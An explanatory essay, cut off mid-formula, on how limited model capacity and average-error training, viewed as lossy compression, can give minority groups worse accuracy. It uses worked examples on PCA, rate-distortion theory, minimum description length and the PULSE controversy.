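# Underfitting and Unequal Accuracy: How Compression in Machine Learning Can Fail Minority Groups

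## Unequal service, underfitting and the claim that links them

Machine learning gets a computer to perform a task by learning from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers collect the examples (photographs with names attached, recordings with transcripts, scans with diagnoses) and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the examples as well as possible. They then test the model on new examples and usually publish one figure, such as 94% accuracy. Because that figure is an average over everyone in the test, a speech recogniser with an excellent score may still transcribe one dialect badly. Researchers disagree about why such gaps arise. One explanation is that the models are too simple to capture all the patterns in their data, and the patterns they miss are the ones that matter to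 few people.

### Harm without a refusal

Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring unfairness, calls this problem a quality-of-service harm. Such a harm can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it neither grants nor withholds any opportunity, resource or information. For example, a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face might fail on one attempt in fifty for light-skinned owners and one in five for dark-skinned owners. Nobody has lost a job or a loan, but the phone works less well for dark-skinned owners, who paid full price for it.

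An allocation harm, by contrast, occurs when a system gives out or withholds something of value, such as a job interview, a school place or a mortgage. Wallach and Dudík make the same distinction in *Fairness-related harms in AI systems*, a Microsoft Research webinar. They place allocation harms in high-stakes fields such as employment and finance, and use speech recognition and face detection as their examples of unequal service.

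The line between poor service and allocation harm is not firm. *Fairness*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, counts poor service as one form of allocation harm, and the same fault can cause both. A face recogniser that mistakes one person for another is a nuisance in a photo album, but when police use it, the error can lead to a wrongful arrest. This happened to Robert Williams, whose case Abeba Birhane cites in her article on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

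Fairlearn's maintainers define unfairness by its effects on people rather than its causes, because the causes often occur together, make one another worse and are hard to tell apart. That is sensible for an audit, but a developer who wants to close the gap also needs to know the cause. Adding photographs of dark-skinned faces will help if the training data has too few of them, but will do little if the model lacks the capacity to learn what they contain.

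### Fitting too little and fitting too much

The usual recipe is average-error training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation. It looks for the model with the lowest error averaged over all training examples. Each example counts once, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Where nine people in ten belong to a majority,

average error = 0.9 × majority error + 0.1 × minority error,

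and taking one percentage point off the majority's error lowers the average as much as taking nine points off the minority's.

The candidates come from a model class, the set of all functions the learning method can choose from. For example, all straight lines form one class, and all polynomial curves up to the fifth degree form a larger class that includes the lines. A class's capacity is the number of different patterns it can represent.

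Suppose a crop's yield rises with rainfall up to a point and then falls. A straight line cannot follow that pattern, so even the best one has large errors on the fields used to fit it. This is underfitting, where a model fails to capture real patterns in the data and so has high error even on its training examples. Data from ten times as many fields would not help. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are fields has the opposite problem, overfitting. It can pass through every point, including the field that did badly because cows damaged the crop, but it will predict next year's harvest poorly. An overfitted model has low error on its training examples and high error on new ones.

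A model can also underfit one part of its data while fitting the rest well. If nine in ten farms are in dry country, where more rain always means more grain, a straight line relating rain to grain fits them well but misjudges the tenth, which is on wet ground.

"Underfitting" also has a looser use that causes confusion. Birhane applies it to a model that misses a group's patterns because it had too little data from that group. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), a study of how users might correct a platform's errors, likewise uses the word for the result of cutting a group's examples too far. A model that matches all twenty of a group's training examples and then fails on the next thousand people had too little data, which is a different problem from underfitting in the narrow sense and needs a different remedy.

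### What an average can hide

The following figures are invented. Two models each serve 1,000 people, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority.

| | Majority errors | Minority errors | Average error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 of 900 (4%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 6.0% | 20 points | 6 to 1 |
| Model B | 9 of 900 (1%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 2.1% | 11 points | 12 to 1 |

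Model A is 94% accurate overall but wrong for almost a quarter of the minority. Model B is more accurate for both groups, but whether it is also more equal depends on how the gap is measured. The difference between the groups' error rates shrinks from 20 points under Model A to 11 under Model B, but the ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's doubles. The ratio of error rates therefore favours Model A, while the ratio of accuracies favours Model B, because the minority's accuracy is 79% of the majority's under Model A and 89% under Model B. Fairlearn's software reports both differences and ratios, and a reader who sees only one should ask about the other.

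Worst-group error, the error rate of the group for which the model does worst, avoids the problem because it does not measure the gap between groups. It is 24% for Model A and 12% for Model B. Bounded group loss, a related criterion in the Fairlearn guide, sets a ceiling that no group's average error may exceed. With a ceiling of 15%, Model B passes and Model A does not. Both measures depend on someone having listed the right groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a proof that training for the worst of the known groups gives no direct control over the error of a group missing from the list, and can leave that group with more errors than ordinary training would.

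None of these figures separates the error due to sharing a model from the error due to the difficulty of the task. Excess error isolates the first. It is a group's error under the shared model minus its error under the best model of the same class for that group alone. Suppose the best model of A's class, built only for the minority, would still get 9% of the minority wrong. A gets 24% wrong, so the excess error is 15 points. Now suppose the best such model also gets 24% wrong. The excess error is zero, but the minority's error is just as high, because the class may contain no good rule for it. A small excess error therefore doesn't rule out the model class as the source of a group's errors.

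### The claim and three rivals

The claim is that a model class of limited capacity cannot represent every pattern in its training data, and that training to minimize average error is likely to drop the patterns that matter only for a small group, because it weights each pattern by the number of examples it helps to explain. That group then gets more errors than it would under a model with more capacity, or under an equally simple model of its own, while the average barely changes. This can happen without anyone involved being prejudiced. On this view, a trained model resembles the product of lossy compression, which stores data in fewer bits by permanently discarding some of it. JPEG photographs are a familiar example. Henry Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, describes a phone picture that takes up 25 megabytes in raw form and 3 as a JPEG, with no difference that a casual viewer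 would notice. A JPEG discards detail that few people look at, but on this view a model's losses cause errors for a particular group of people.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves a formal version of the claim. If no model in the class performs well on a group, a disparity can persist even when the data are abundant, balanced between groups and free of noise. Limited capacity alone can therefore produce a gap. The theorem assumes that no model in the class performs well on the group, so it does not show how often this is true of the model classes developers use.

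Three other explanations compete with this one, and any of them can produce the same row in a table of error rates.

A group may have too few examples in the training data. The Carnegie Mellon chapter notes that Sikhs make up less than 0.2% of the United States population, so a random sample will contain very few of them, and training may not distinguish their sparse data from outliers. In this case a larger model may not help, and may simply memorise those few examples. More data from the group is the natural remedy, though its effect varies. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports experiments that trained one starting model further on data sets in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%, for groups defined by sex, ethnicity, type of image, date and other attributes. It concludes that current explanations of when a group's share matters are unreliable.

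Noise is error that no model could remove with the available input features. The Carnegie Mellon chapter describes a system that ranks applicants to graduate school by their letters of recommendation. It works well for applicants whose referees know the American conventions and may work poorly for those from countries where referees express support differently. If the foreign letters differ only in their conventions, a richer model could learn those conventions from enough letters. If referees there write the same polite sentences for everyone, the letters don't contain the needed information, and neither more capacity nor more training data would help. Terminology varies here too, since *No-Free-Fairness* lists limited features among the sources of limited capacity.

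The remaining possible cause is wrong labels. If doctors have missed a disease more often in women, a model that learns their diagnoses accurately will miss it more often too. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a test of this on medical images. For each combination of data set and patient attribute, the researchers trained ten models on labels with one group under-diagnosed and ten on the original clean labels, then judged all of them against clean labels. The bad labels significantly reduced performance only where a model could easily tell the two groups apart from the images, with a separability score of at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Below that, performance for the under-diagnosed group mostly recovered because the group shared a rule with the correctly labelled one, whereas the main claim is that sharing a rule harms minorities.

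The possible causes are a model that is too simple, too few examples, unpredictable outcomes and false answers in the training data. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a 2019 review of medical AI, divides unfairness almost the same way, into models selected to suit the majority, inadequate data from minorities, and noise in outcomes. Separating these causes in practice takes a deliberately designed experiment. In one condition of *Test-Time Collective Action*, the researchers created a shortage of examples by picking a tenth of the groups at random and keeping only 10% of their examples (30% in one data set). In the other condition, they removed no data and took the worst-served tenth of groups, whose poor service, they say, came from an unknown mixture of model weakness and natural imbalance.

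### From a blurred photograph to a theory of compression

The argument over causes became a public quarrel in June 2020. A group at Duke University had built PULSE, a system that takes a low-resolution photograph of a face and returns a sharp one. PULSE searches through the faces that an image generator called StyleGAN can produce and returns one that, when shrunk, matches the blurred input. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the generator and the search procedure have to supply the missing detail. On 20 June a Twitter user posted a blurred picture of Barack Obama that PULSE had turned into a sharp picture of a white man. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* lists other failures, including a white Muhammad Ali and a blond Samuel L. Jackson.

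Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, offered an explanation the next day: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that the generator had learned from mostly white faces and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The exchange grew bitter, and by the end of the month LeCun had announced that he was leaving Twitter (Synced, 2020).

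LeCun went beyond the slogan in tweets collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, where he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture of the model, the objective function and the manner of deployment. He held that data had become the main one, because modern networks learn features from raw inputs and no longer depend on features that engineers design. He also wrote that choosing between logistic regression (a simple linear method) and a large neural network working from pixels would not bias a system towards people of certain types, which comes close to denying the capacity claim outright. The people whose replies appear in the collection argued against this, but none presented an experiment that varied the size of a model.

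In one reply, El Mahdi El Mhamdi did name a mechanism. He predicted that training on the whole American population with squared error would make almost everyone look white, and that absolute error might let more people look Black. He was right that the choice of error measure matters, but in the simplest case the effect is the opposite. If a model must give a single number for everybody, squared error leads it to the mean, which a minority shifts a little, while absolute error leads it to the median, which a minority may not shift at all.

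The evidence on PULSE points to both its training data and its search procedure. Its makers blamed racially imbalanced training data, and according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a report in the newsletter The Batch, a version trained on a more diverse collection was 79% to 90% accurate with respect to race. But according to a Verge report preserved in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model and the same blurred photo of Obama, started the search from different random points, and obtained more faces that were not white. The data were identical, so the search procedure must have contributed. Neither finding concerns underfitting, since neither test changed the system's capacity.

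The following year, Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google Brain, brought capacity into the argument. *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its data. Hooker points out that the degree of a polynomial is well known to affect accuracy on new data, so it is odd to suppose that such choices have no effect on who gets the errors. She compares training a model to building a house from a fixed supply of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Most real data have a long tail, made up of many kinds of example that are each rare. If a protected group is in that tail, a design choice that reduces accuracy on rare examples also reduces accuracy on the group.

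She cites her own experiments on shrinking trained networks, in which the losses in accuracy fell disproportionately on rare attributes. She also cites other researchers' finding that differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person, lowered accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. She adds that networks learn unusual examples late, so a developer who stops training early is also choosing whom the model serves. She argues that repairing the data is seldom feasible because it requires knowing which attributes matter and having labels for them, whereas a developer can always change the model. She attributes the harm to the data and the design together, without advising anyone to neglect data, and her examples all begin with a group that the data under-represent.

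*The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem* (2021), an essay published that March, covers much the same material but draws a more sardonic moral. Many readers found it as a repost on the blog Symmetrical Data Security. Another blog, Subrealism, ran an extract titled *If A Representation Is "A Bid For Power"* (2021), which credits the Substack newsletter Doxa. The author is almost certainly Jon Stokes, a founder of the technology site Ars Technica, because the essayist mentions discussing Gebru's departure from Google on the podcast BARPod, and Stokes was the guest on that episode, *What In The Everloving Name Of Diversity, Equity, And Inclusion*.

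Stokes uses the example of a printed page of Plato with commentary in the margins. If storage is short, one keeps the Greek text and drops the commentary. He argues that any representation involves deciding what counts as signal, ranking the parts of the signal, and checking the result against what one chose to preserve. His other example is the red and blue map of American presidential elections, which reduces each state to one bit and the whole country to 6.25 bytes. In his account, what AI ethics researchers call model bias is also "corner cases tossed out by lossy compression." He read papers that Hooker had recommended and found the same pattern in each, with common features preserved and rare ones degraded.

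Stokes presents this as deflating Hooker's and Gebru's position, but he accepts its substance. He agrees that most algorithms will amplify the centre of the data and silence its margins, but denies that this is news or that LeCun was ignorant of it. His claim that nobody ever showed PULSE to be biased independently of its training data is weaker, given Klingemann's test nine months earlier. The papers he reviews also fit the rival explanation of scarcity, since the features that suffer in them are rare. Several of the papers concern model compression, in which engineers shrink an already trained network, whereas his thesis also covers ordinary training. He concedes that stopping training early "isn't quite the same as compression" but treats it as compression anyway, which is reasonable for a metaphor. Testing it would require measuring how much a model keeps and how much error results from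 losing the rest, which information theory has long called rate and distortion.

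## How lossy compression decides what to discard

The exact relationship between rate and distortion in information theory explains how a summary that is good on average can lose all information about a small group. But writers on this subject use "compression" to mean four different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

| Kind of compression | What gets smaller | What gets lost |
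|---|---|---|
| Minimum description length | A message containing a model and the data | Nothing |
| Rate-distortion theory, including the information bottleneck | The number of bits kept about each example | Whatever the error measure counts least |
| Model compression | A trained network | Some of its weights, or some of their precision |
| Image compression | The picture files that a model receives | Fine detail |

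The view that learning is compression rests on minimum description length and rate-distortion theory. Model compression starts only after the learning is over.

Compressing images before a model processes them can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) measured face recognition on pictures compressed to a kilobyte or less, using the equal-error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. The rates stayed low and the ranking of the groups hardly changed, but the gap between groups grew, and it grew sharply with a few file formats, notably JPEG 2000. No recogniser, however large, can restore detail that is no longer in the file, so this harm is closer to noise than to underfitting.

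### The price of a rule

The minimum description length principle treats learning as a search for the shortest message. Suppose a hospital wants to send a list of diagnoses to a colleague who already has the patients' scans. It could send the diagnoses one by one. Alternatively, it could send a rule for reading the scans, followed by just enough information to correct the rule's mistakes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe this as a two-part code, whose length is

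total bits = L(model) + Σ −log₂ p(label given input).

L(model) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A correct label given probability one half takes one bit to encode, and one given probability 0.99 takes about a seventieth of a bit. The best model has the smallest total for the model and labels together, so a complicated rule is worth including only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the model.

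Suppose a rule takes 500 bits to write down and saves half a bit on each example it covers. It breaks even at 1,000 covered examples. That requires a data set of about 1,010 examples if the rule covers 99% of people, and 100,000 if it covers 1%. If a 99% majority and a 1% minority each need such a rule and the data set has 50,000 examples, the majority's rule saves 24,750 bits and the minority's saves 250. The minority's rule takes more bits to write down than it saves, so the shortest message leaves it out.

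Because the code is lossless, the receiver still gets every label, but the minority's labels are sent as a long list of corrections instead of following from a rule. A deployed system consists only of the model and has no list of corrections for its future users, so it can fail the minority group even though the code is lossless.

The cause in this example is scarce data, because nothing limits the model class. Each rule needs to cover 1,000 examples, and a larger sample from the same population would eventually contain enough minority examples for the model to include their rule. By contrast, more data would never help a straight line fit a curve. Using minimum description length to argue for the capacity claim therefore supports, at least in part, the rival claim that the cause is scarce data.

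Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks behave in this way. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions even when a more complex one would predict better. In their theory, the expected length of the message is the length of the model's description plus the number of training examples times the average length needed to encode each one. Only the second part grows with the size of the data set, so an ideal learner switches from a shorter rule to a longer one once the number of examples exceeds the extra length of the longer rule divided by the length it saves per example. In the example above, that threshold is 500/0.495, or about 1,010 examples, for the majority and 500/0.005, or 100,000 examples, for the minority.

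In their test, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. Each image carried three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that matched the answer in some settings but not others, and a small watermark from a bank of patterns. The researchers controlled how reliable each clue was and how many watermarks there were to memorise. They estimated how complex each rule was from how many examples a network took to learn it, then calculated the amount of training data at which the network should switch from one clue to another. The predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976.

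With little data, the networks relied on colour, an easy shortcut, and with more data they learned the shapes. With more still, they began to memorise watermarks, which would fail in a new setting. Leaving out a complex rule can therefore help as well as harm. The groups in this experiment were artificial settings, not groups of people. Marty and colleagues also note that their theory assumes separate clues, whereas real networks blend several and change over gradually. The calculations for the ideal learner are exact, but the evidence that networks resemble it comes from experiments on coloured digits.

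Yang and colleagues prove part of the connection between compression and accuracy on new examples, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They measure the extra bits a network needs when it must predict each batch of labels after training only on the earlier batches. On average, these extra bits set an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, and that limit gives a guarantee about errors on new examples. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures, the extra bits tracked the gap between training and test error with correlations above 0.9. They add that researchers still dispute whether a preference for simple models explains the success of networks large enough to memorise their data. Their guarantee concerns error averaged over everyone, so a small group could still have a high error rate.

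Simplicity bias can also hurt a group that is not small. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built a task from CIFAR-100 with two groups of equal size. In the easy group, a network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and in the hard group, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. When each group had its own network, the one for the hard group was less accurate. Training a single network on both groups widened the gap, an effect Bell and Sagun call difficulty amplification. They found it again in two more realistic tasks, estimating age from faces across racial groups and recognising household objects across income levels.

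The shared network in the CIFAR-100 test eventually classified every training example correctly in both groups. The accuracy gap between the groups appeared only on new images, so it was not underfitting in the narrow sense. It was also hard to predict. Bell and Sagun tried to predict from the images alone which pairs of classes a network would confuse, but their measure explained about 6% of the variation.

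### A budget of bits

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, deals with messages too short to carry everything. Its central formula is

R(D) = the smallest I(X; X̂) for which the average of d(X, X̂) is at most D.

X is the original, X̂ is the receiver's reconstruction, and d is the chosen measure of error. I(X; X̂) is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Shannon proved that no code can keep the average error down to D with fewer than R(D) bits per example, and that codes for long runs of examples can get arbitrarily close to that limit. The theorem applies to a given d but doesn't determine which d to use.

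To see how much depends on d, imagine a population in which people differ in only two measurements. Nine tenths of them vary only along axis 1, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The other tenth vary only along axis 2, with a variance of 4. Both groups have a mean of zero on both axes. Over the whole population, the variance is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 along axis 1 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 along axis 2. If a summary has room for one axis and the goal is the lowest average squared error, it should keep axis 1. The majority then loses nothing, but every member of the minority is mapped to the same point, zero, even though the minority's variance is four times the majority's.

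A summary can also record a measurement coarsely instead of keeping or dropping it entirely. For Gaussian data, which follow a bell curve, the squared error left after spending R bits on an axis with variance σ² is

D = σ² × 2^(−2R),

so each bit cuts the error to a quarter. It follows from the formula that a small extra amount of rate reduces the error in proportion to the error still left on that axis. The next fraction of a bit should therefore always go to the axis with more error left. Axis 1 starts with 0.9 and axis 2 with 0.4, so all the bits go to axis 1 until its error has fallen to 0.4. That takes

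½ log₂(0.9 / 0.4) ≈ 0.585 bits per person.

The minority's axis gets no bits below that rate, and the axes share any bits above it equally. Engineers call this reverse water-filling because the remaining error is like a water level that falls as the rate rises, and an axis gets bits only when the level drops below its variance.

The calculation is exact for independent Gaussian measurements, but the people in the example do not fit that description, since each person varies along only one axis. A code could exploit this by using about 0.47 bits per person to record the person's group and the remaining bits to record their position on that group's axis. At 0.585 bits per person, this code does worse on average, with an error of 0.98 against 0.80 for the code that treats everyone alike. The two codes have the same average error at about 0.87 bits, and above that the code that records group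 does better. At 1.5 bits, its average error is 0.28 against 0.42, and the error is the same for both groups. In this example, the minority's loss comes from a tight budget combined with a code that does not distinguish between people. With a larger budget, even a designer who cared only about average error would choose the code that serves both groups equally.

The choice of error measure matters as much as the budget. The next table uses the same population and still summarises each person by their position along one axis, which can point in any direction. Only the error measure that the designer minimises changes.

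| What the designer minimises | Best single axis | Majority's error (of 1) | Minority's error (of 4) | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over people | Axis 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Average error over groups, each counting half | Axis 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The largest error of either group | 63° from axis 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The largest share of its own variance that either group loses | 45° from axis 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 |

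We cannot tell from the data which of these error measures is right. A designer who chooses to minimize the average error across all people has already decided to accept lower accuracy for the minority, even if no one discussed it.

### Equal numbers and unequal summaries

The one-axis summary is the simplest case of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that replaces many measurements with positions along a few axes, chosen to minimize squared error. The link between compression and limited capacity is literal in PCA, because the number of axes sets both how much the summary keeps and which functions the method can choose from. A classifier differs in that it may have millions of weights and no fixed limit on bits per example, and its users care about wrong answers rather than how well it could rebuild the input.

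Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, ran PCA on a public collection of face photographs, each 42 by 42 pixels. Women's faces had a higher average reconstruction error than men's, and when keeping 20 of a possible 1,764 axes, the gap was as much as 10% of the total error. The gap remained when the researchers drew samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely.

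Groups of equal size have equal weight in the average, but one may still be harder to summarise. If the two groups in the worked example were the same size, the pooled variances would be 0.5 and 2, the summary would keep axis 2, and the group with the smaller variance would lose everything. A gap in raw error can also arise because one group needs more axes than the other under any summary. Samadi and colleagues therefore measured each group's excess error, which is how much its loss exceeds that of the best summary of the same size for that group alone. On the face photographs, ordinary PCA gave women a much higher excess error than men. For the samples with equal numbers they reported only raw error, so that test does not show how much of the gap came from sharing a summary.

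Their alternative, Fair PCA, minimises the larger of the two groups' average excess errors. They prove that the two errors are equal at the best solution, as in the worked example, where each group loses 0.8. Their algorithm runs in a reasonable time and does at least as well as the best fair summary of a given size if allowed one extra axis. For more than two groups, the number of extra axes is at most the number of groups minus one. In the worked example, a second axis removes all the error. On the face photographs, with no extra axis, women's losses fell and men's rose, to a level roughly in the middle.

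One could avoid the conflict by fitting a separate summary to each group. Samadi and colleagues rejected this on legal and ethical grounds, since it means treating people differently because of their sex or race. Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019) add in *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis* that a small group may have too few examples to support a good summary of its own.

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, allow degrees of fairness. They minimise

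average error + λ × the largest excess error of any group,

where λ sets how heavily the worst-served group counts. They prove that, under a condition on the data, a small λ reduces the largest excess error in proportion to λ, while the average error rises only in proportion to λ². The first improvements for the worst-served group are then almost free.

A small penalty helps only when the worst-served group's measurements vary together across the kept and the discarded axes, because a slight tilt of the kept axes then picks up some of what the group was losing. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, since the minority does not vary along axis 1. Xu and colleagues prove that in such cases a small penalty changes nothing. In the example, the best summary stays on axis 1 until λ reaches one eighth, then jumps to the tilted axis on which both groups lose 0.8. Somebody who tried only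 a few small penalties on such data would wrongly conclude that the method did not work.

They also tried the method on real data, a week of wrist-sensor readings from each of 6,055 participants in an American health survey. Each person's average day became 288 numbers, one for every five minutes, and PCA reduced these to two. The four age groups differed in size but counted equally in the average. Even so, ordinary PCA did worst on people aged 6 to 17 in 29 of 30 random divisions of the data. With λ at 0.1, the largest excess error among people held back for testing fell by a median of 18.5%, while the average error rose by only 0.05%. Excess error rose in the other three age groups, so the youngest group's gain came partly at their expense.

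### Language models and the information bottleneck

A summary that can rebuild its input is not always the goal. A doctor who wants to predict a disease doesn't need to reconstruct the whole medical record. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, measures the quality of a summary by what it reveals about a target. It looks for the summary Z of an input X that minimises

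I(X; Z) − β × I(Y; Z),

where Y is the target and β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. The term I(X; Z) is the rate. Distortion is the information about Y that the summary fails to keep. At a very low β, the best summary treats all inputs as identical, and as β grows it keeps everything relevant to Y. Anything that does not help to predict Y is, by definition, waste.

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that deep networks learn in this way. In their account, a network first gains information about the target and then, in a longer phase, discards irrelevant information about the input. Some experiments on small networks seemed to confirm this, but other experiments did not. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks built with ReLU, a common type of unit that passes on positive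 signals and blocks negative ones. Gabrié and colleagues, however, found that compression can occur if the task mixes relevant and irrelevant information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the ReLU networks without a compression phase still did well on new examples. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) points out that part of the disagreement arises because mutual information is hard to estimate inside a large network.

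Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, acknowledge these doubts and extend the test to large language models. They applied a faster way of estimating information to OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish snapshots from training. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters followed the two phases. Their internal representations first gained information about the next word and then, at about the time prediction error levelled off, lost information about the input. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then wavered and drifted slowly away from the optimum.

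The smallest model compressed worst by this measure, which doesn't fit well with the idea that less capacity means more discarding. It held more information about single tokens (words or pieces of words) and less about their context than the larger models did. A small network can therefore keep too much useless information and too little useful information at the same time, so the number of parameters is a poor stand-in for rate.

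The researchers also compared 47 finished models from six families on standard tests. The ratio of information about the target to information about the input had a correlation of 0.52 with test performance, while information about the target alone had almost none. How well a model's representations separated answers that people preferred from answers that they rejected had a stronger correlation, 0.76, so the content that survived compression was a better guide to performance than the degree of compression.

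These are correlations, and Conklin and colleagues state that their figures are useful for comparing models but do not measure the true information in any of them. Their optimum is also a simplified line that the true limit may fall short of, so a model's distance from the line can overstate its distance from the best possible compression. They measured each model's information over a general sample of web text and did not break it down by language, dialect or community, which is a bigger limitation for studying unequal service. The study supports the view that training discards information in an orderly way, but it cannot show that any group is served worse as a result.

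The argument that compression would harm some groups rests on an analogy, though a reasonable one. Conklin observes in his companion essay that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably discard the only information in the recording, because the format was designed for human ears. For a language model, he writes, the training objective acts as the codec, the scheme that determines what to keep and what to discard. Information is worth keeping if it helps to predict the next token, and the internet over-represents some languages and communities. A regularity found only in a rarely written dialect helps to predict very few tokens, so on this account it should be among the last things a model learns and the first it loses when space is short. Later training on human preferences changes the objective and therefore what counts as an error, so the same model may then lose different information.

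### Discarding the group itself

Forgetting can also serve fairness, if one means something else by the word. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, consider an organisation that wants to share records without letting anyone use them to discriminate. An encoder turns each record X into a short string of bits Z, and a decoder rebuilds the record from Z together with the person's group S. They minimise

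average of −log P(X given Z and S) + β × H(Z),

where H(Z) is the entropy of the code, the number of bits it takes up on average. Because the decoder receives the group separately, any bits spent on it are wasted, and pressure to save bits pushes information about the group out of the code. The reasoning rests on an identity that follows from the rules of mutual information:

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(X; {Z, S}) + I(X; S).

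The last term does not depend on the code, so if the decoder rebuilds the records equally well, the code carries one bit less information about the group for every bit saved.

In *SoFaiR*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022) prove that when distortion is measured as the uncertainty that remains about the record, the least possible information about the group at each distortion D is R(D) + D minus a constant, until it reaches zero. The trade-off between accuracy and secrecy therefore follows from the ordinary rate-distortion curve, R(D).

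In a 2021 study, Gitiaux and Rangwala trained separate networks to guess people's groups from the codes for census, criminal justice and health insurance records. The guesses got worse as the codes got shorter. In the census data, compression reduced the clustering of women by 30% and the clustering of people with similar incomes by only 8%. As the 2022 method removed information about gender from the census records, the codes lost detail first about working hours, then about family relationships and types of occupation, and finally about marital status.

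Fairness here means demographic parity, which requires a system to give favourable decisions at the same rate to every group, whether or not those decisions are right. A lender could satisfy it by approving 30% of applicants in each of two groups, even if it chose carefully in one and at random in the other. Gitiaux and Rangwala say that their objective is not designed for criteria that depend on the true answers, although gaps in false positive rates did shrink in their tests, with some loss of accuracy.

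When the decoder doesn't know each person's group, compression can reveal who belongs to a minority while discarding everything else about them. In the worked example, the summary that keeps only axis 1 does this by putting every member of the minority at exactly zero and hardly anyone else there. If the decoder does know each person's group, one number per person is enough. The encoder records how far along their group's axis a person is, relative to the group's spread, and the decoder puts the number back on the right axis. Neither group then loses any information, and if both follow a bell curve, the number doesn't reveal which group a person belongs to. However, the system must know each person's group when it is used, which is the different treatment that Samadi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

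## What theory says when one simple model serves two groups

The farms on dry and wet ground show how one simple model can fail a minority. Let x be a farm's rainfall and y its grain, both measured as differences from their averages, and suppose x has a variance of 1 on both kinds of ground. Dry farms are the majority and follow y = ax, while wet farms are a share p of the total and follow y = bx. The model predicts y = wx, so training sets only the slope w.

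### One slope for two groups

The average squared error is (a − w)² on dry farms and (b − w)² on wet ones. Average-error training therefore minimises

(1 − p)(a − w)² + p(b − w)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best slope,

w = (1 − p)a + pb,

which is the average of the two true slopes, weighted by the size of each group. Putting it back into the errors gives

majority error = p²(a − b)²

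minority error = (1 − p)²(a − b)².

The minority's error is ((1 − p)/p)² times the majority's, whatever the two slopes are, so a minority that makes up one tenth of the data has 81 times the majority's error.

Now suppose that p = 0.1, a = 1 and b = −1, so that rain helps most farms and harms the rest. The best single slope is 0.8, which gives an error of 0.04 for dry farms and 3.24 for wet ones. A model that ignored rainfall and predicted average grain everywhere would have an error of only 1 on wet farms. With p = 0.1 and a = 1, wet farms do worse under the best single slope than under this average prediction whenever their own slope is between −9 and about 0.47, so it can happen even when both slopes are positive.

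| Choice | Slope | Majority error | Minority error | Average over farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average squared error | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| The same, with ten times as many farms | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Lowest average absolute error | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A slope for each group | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All errors in the table are squared errors. Adding farms in the same proportions doesn't change them, because the formula contains the minority's share but not the number of farms. Weighting the groups equally closes the gap, but it gives both groups the error they would have if the model ignored rainfall. No single slope has a lower worst-group error, because moving the slope away from zero in either direction increases one group's error. A slope of −1 would fit the wet farms perfectly, so all of their error under the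 shared model is excess error.

Raw errors are awkward to compare if one group's outcomes vary more than the other's. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) scores a shared model by

(baseline error − group's error) / (baseline error − group's best error)

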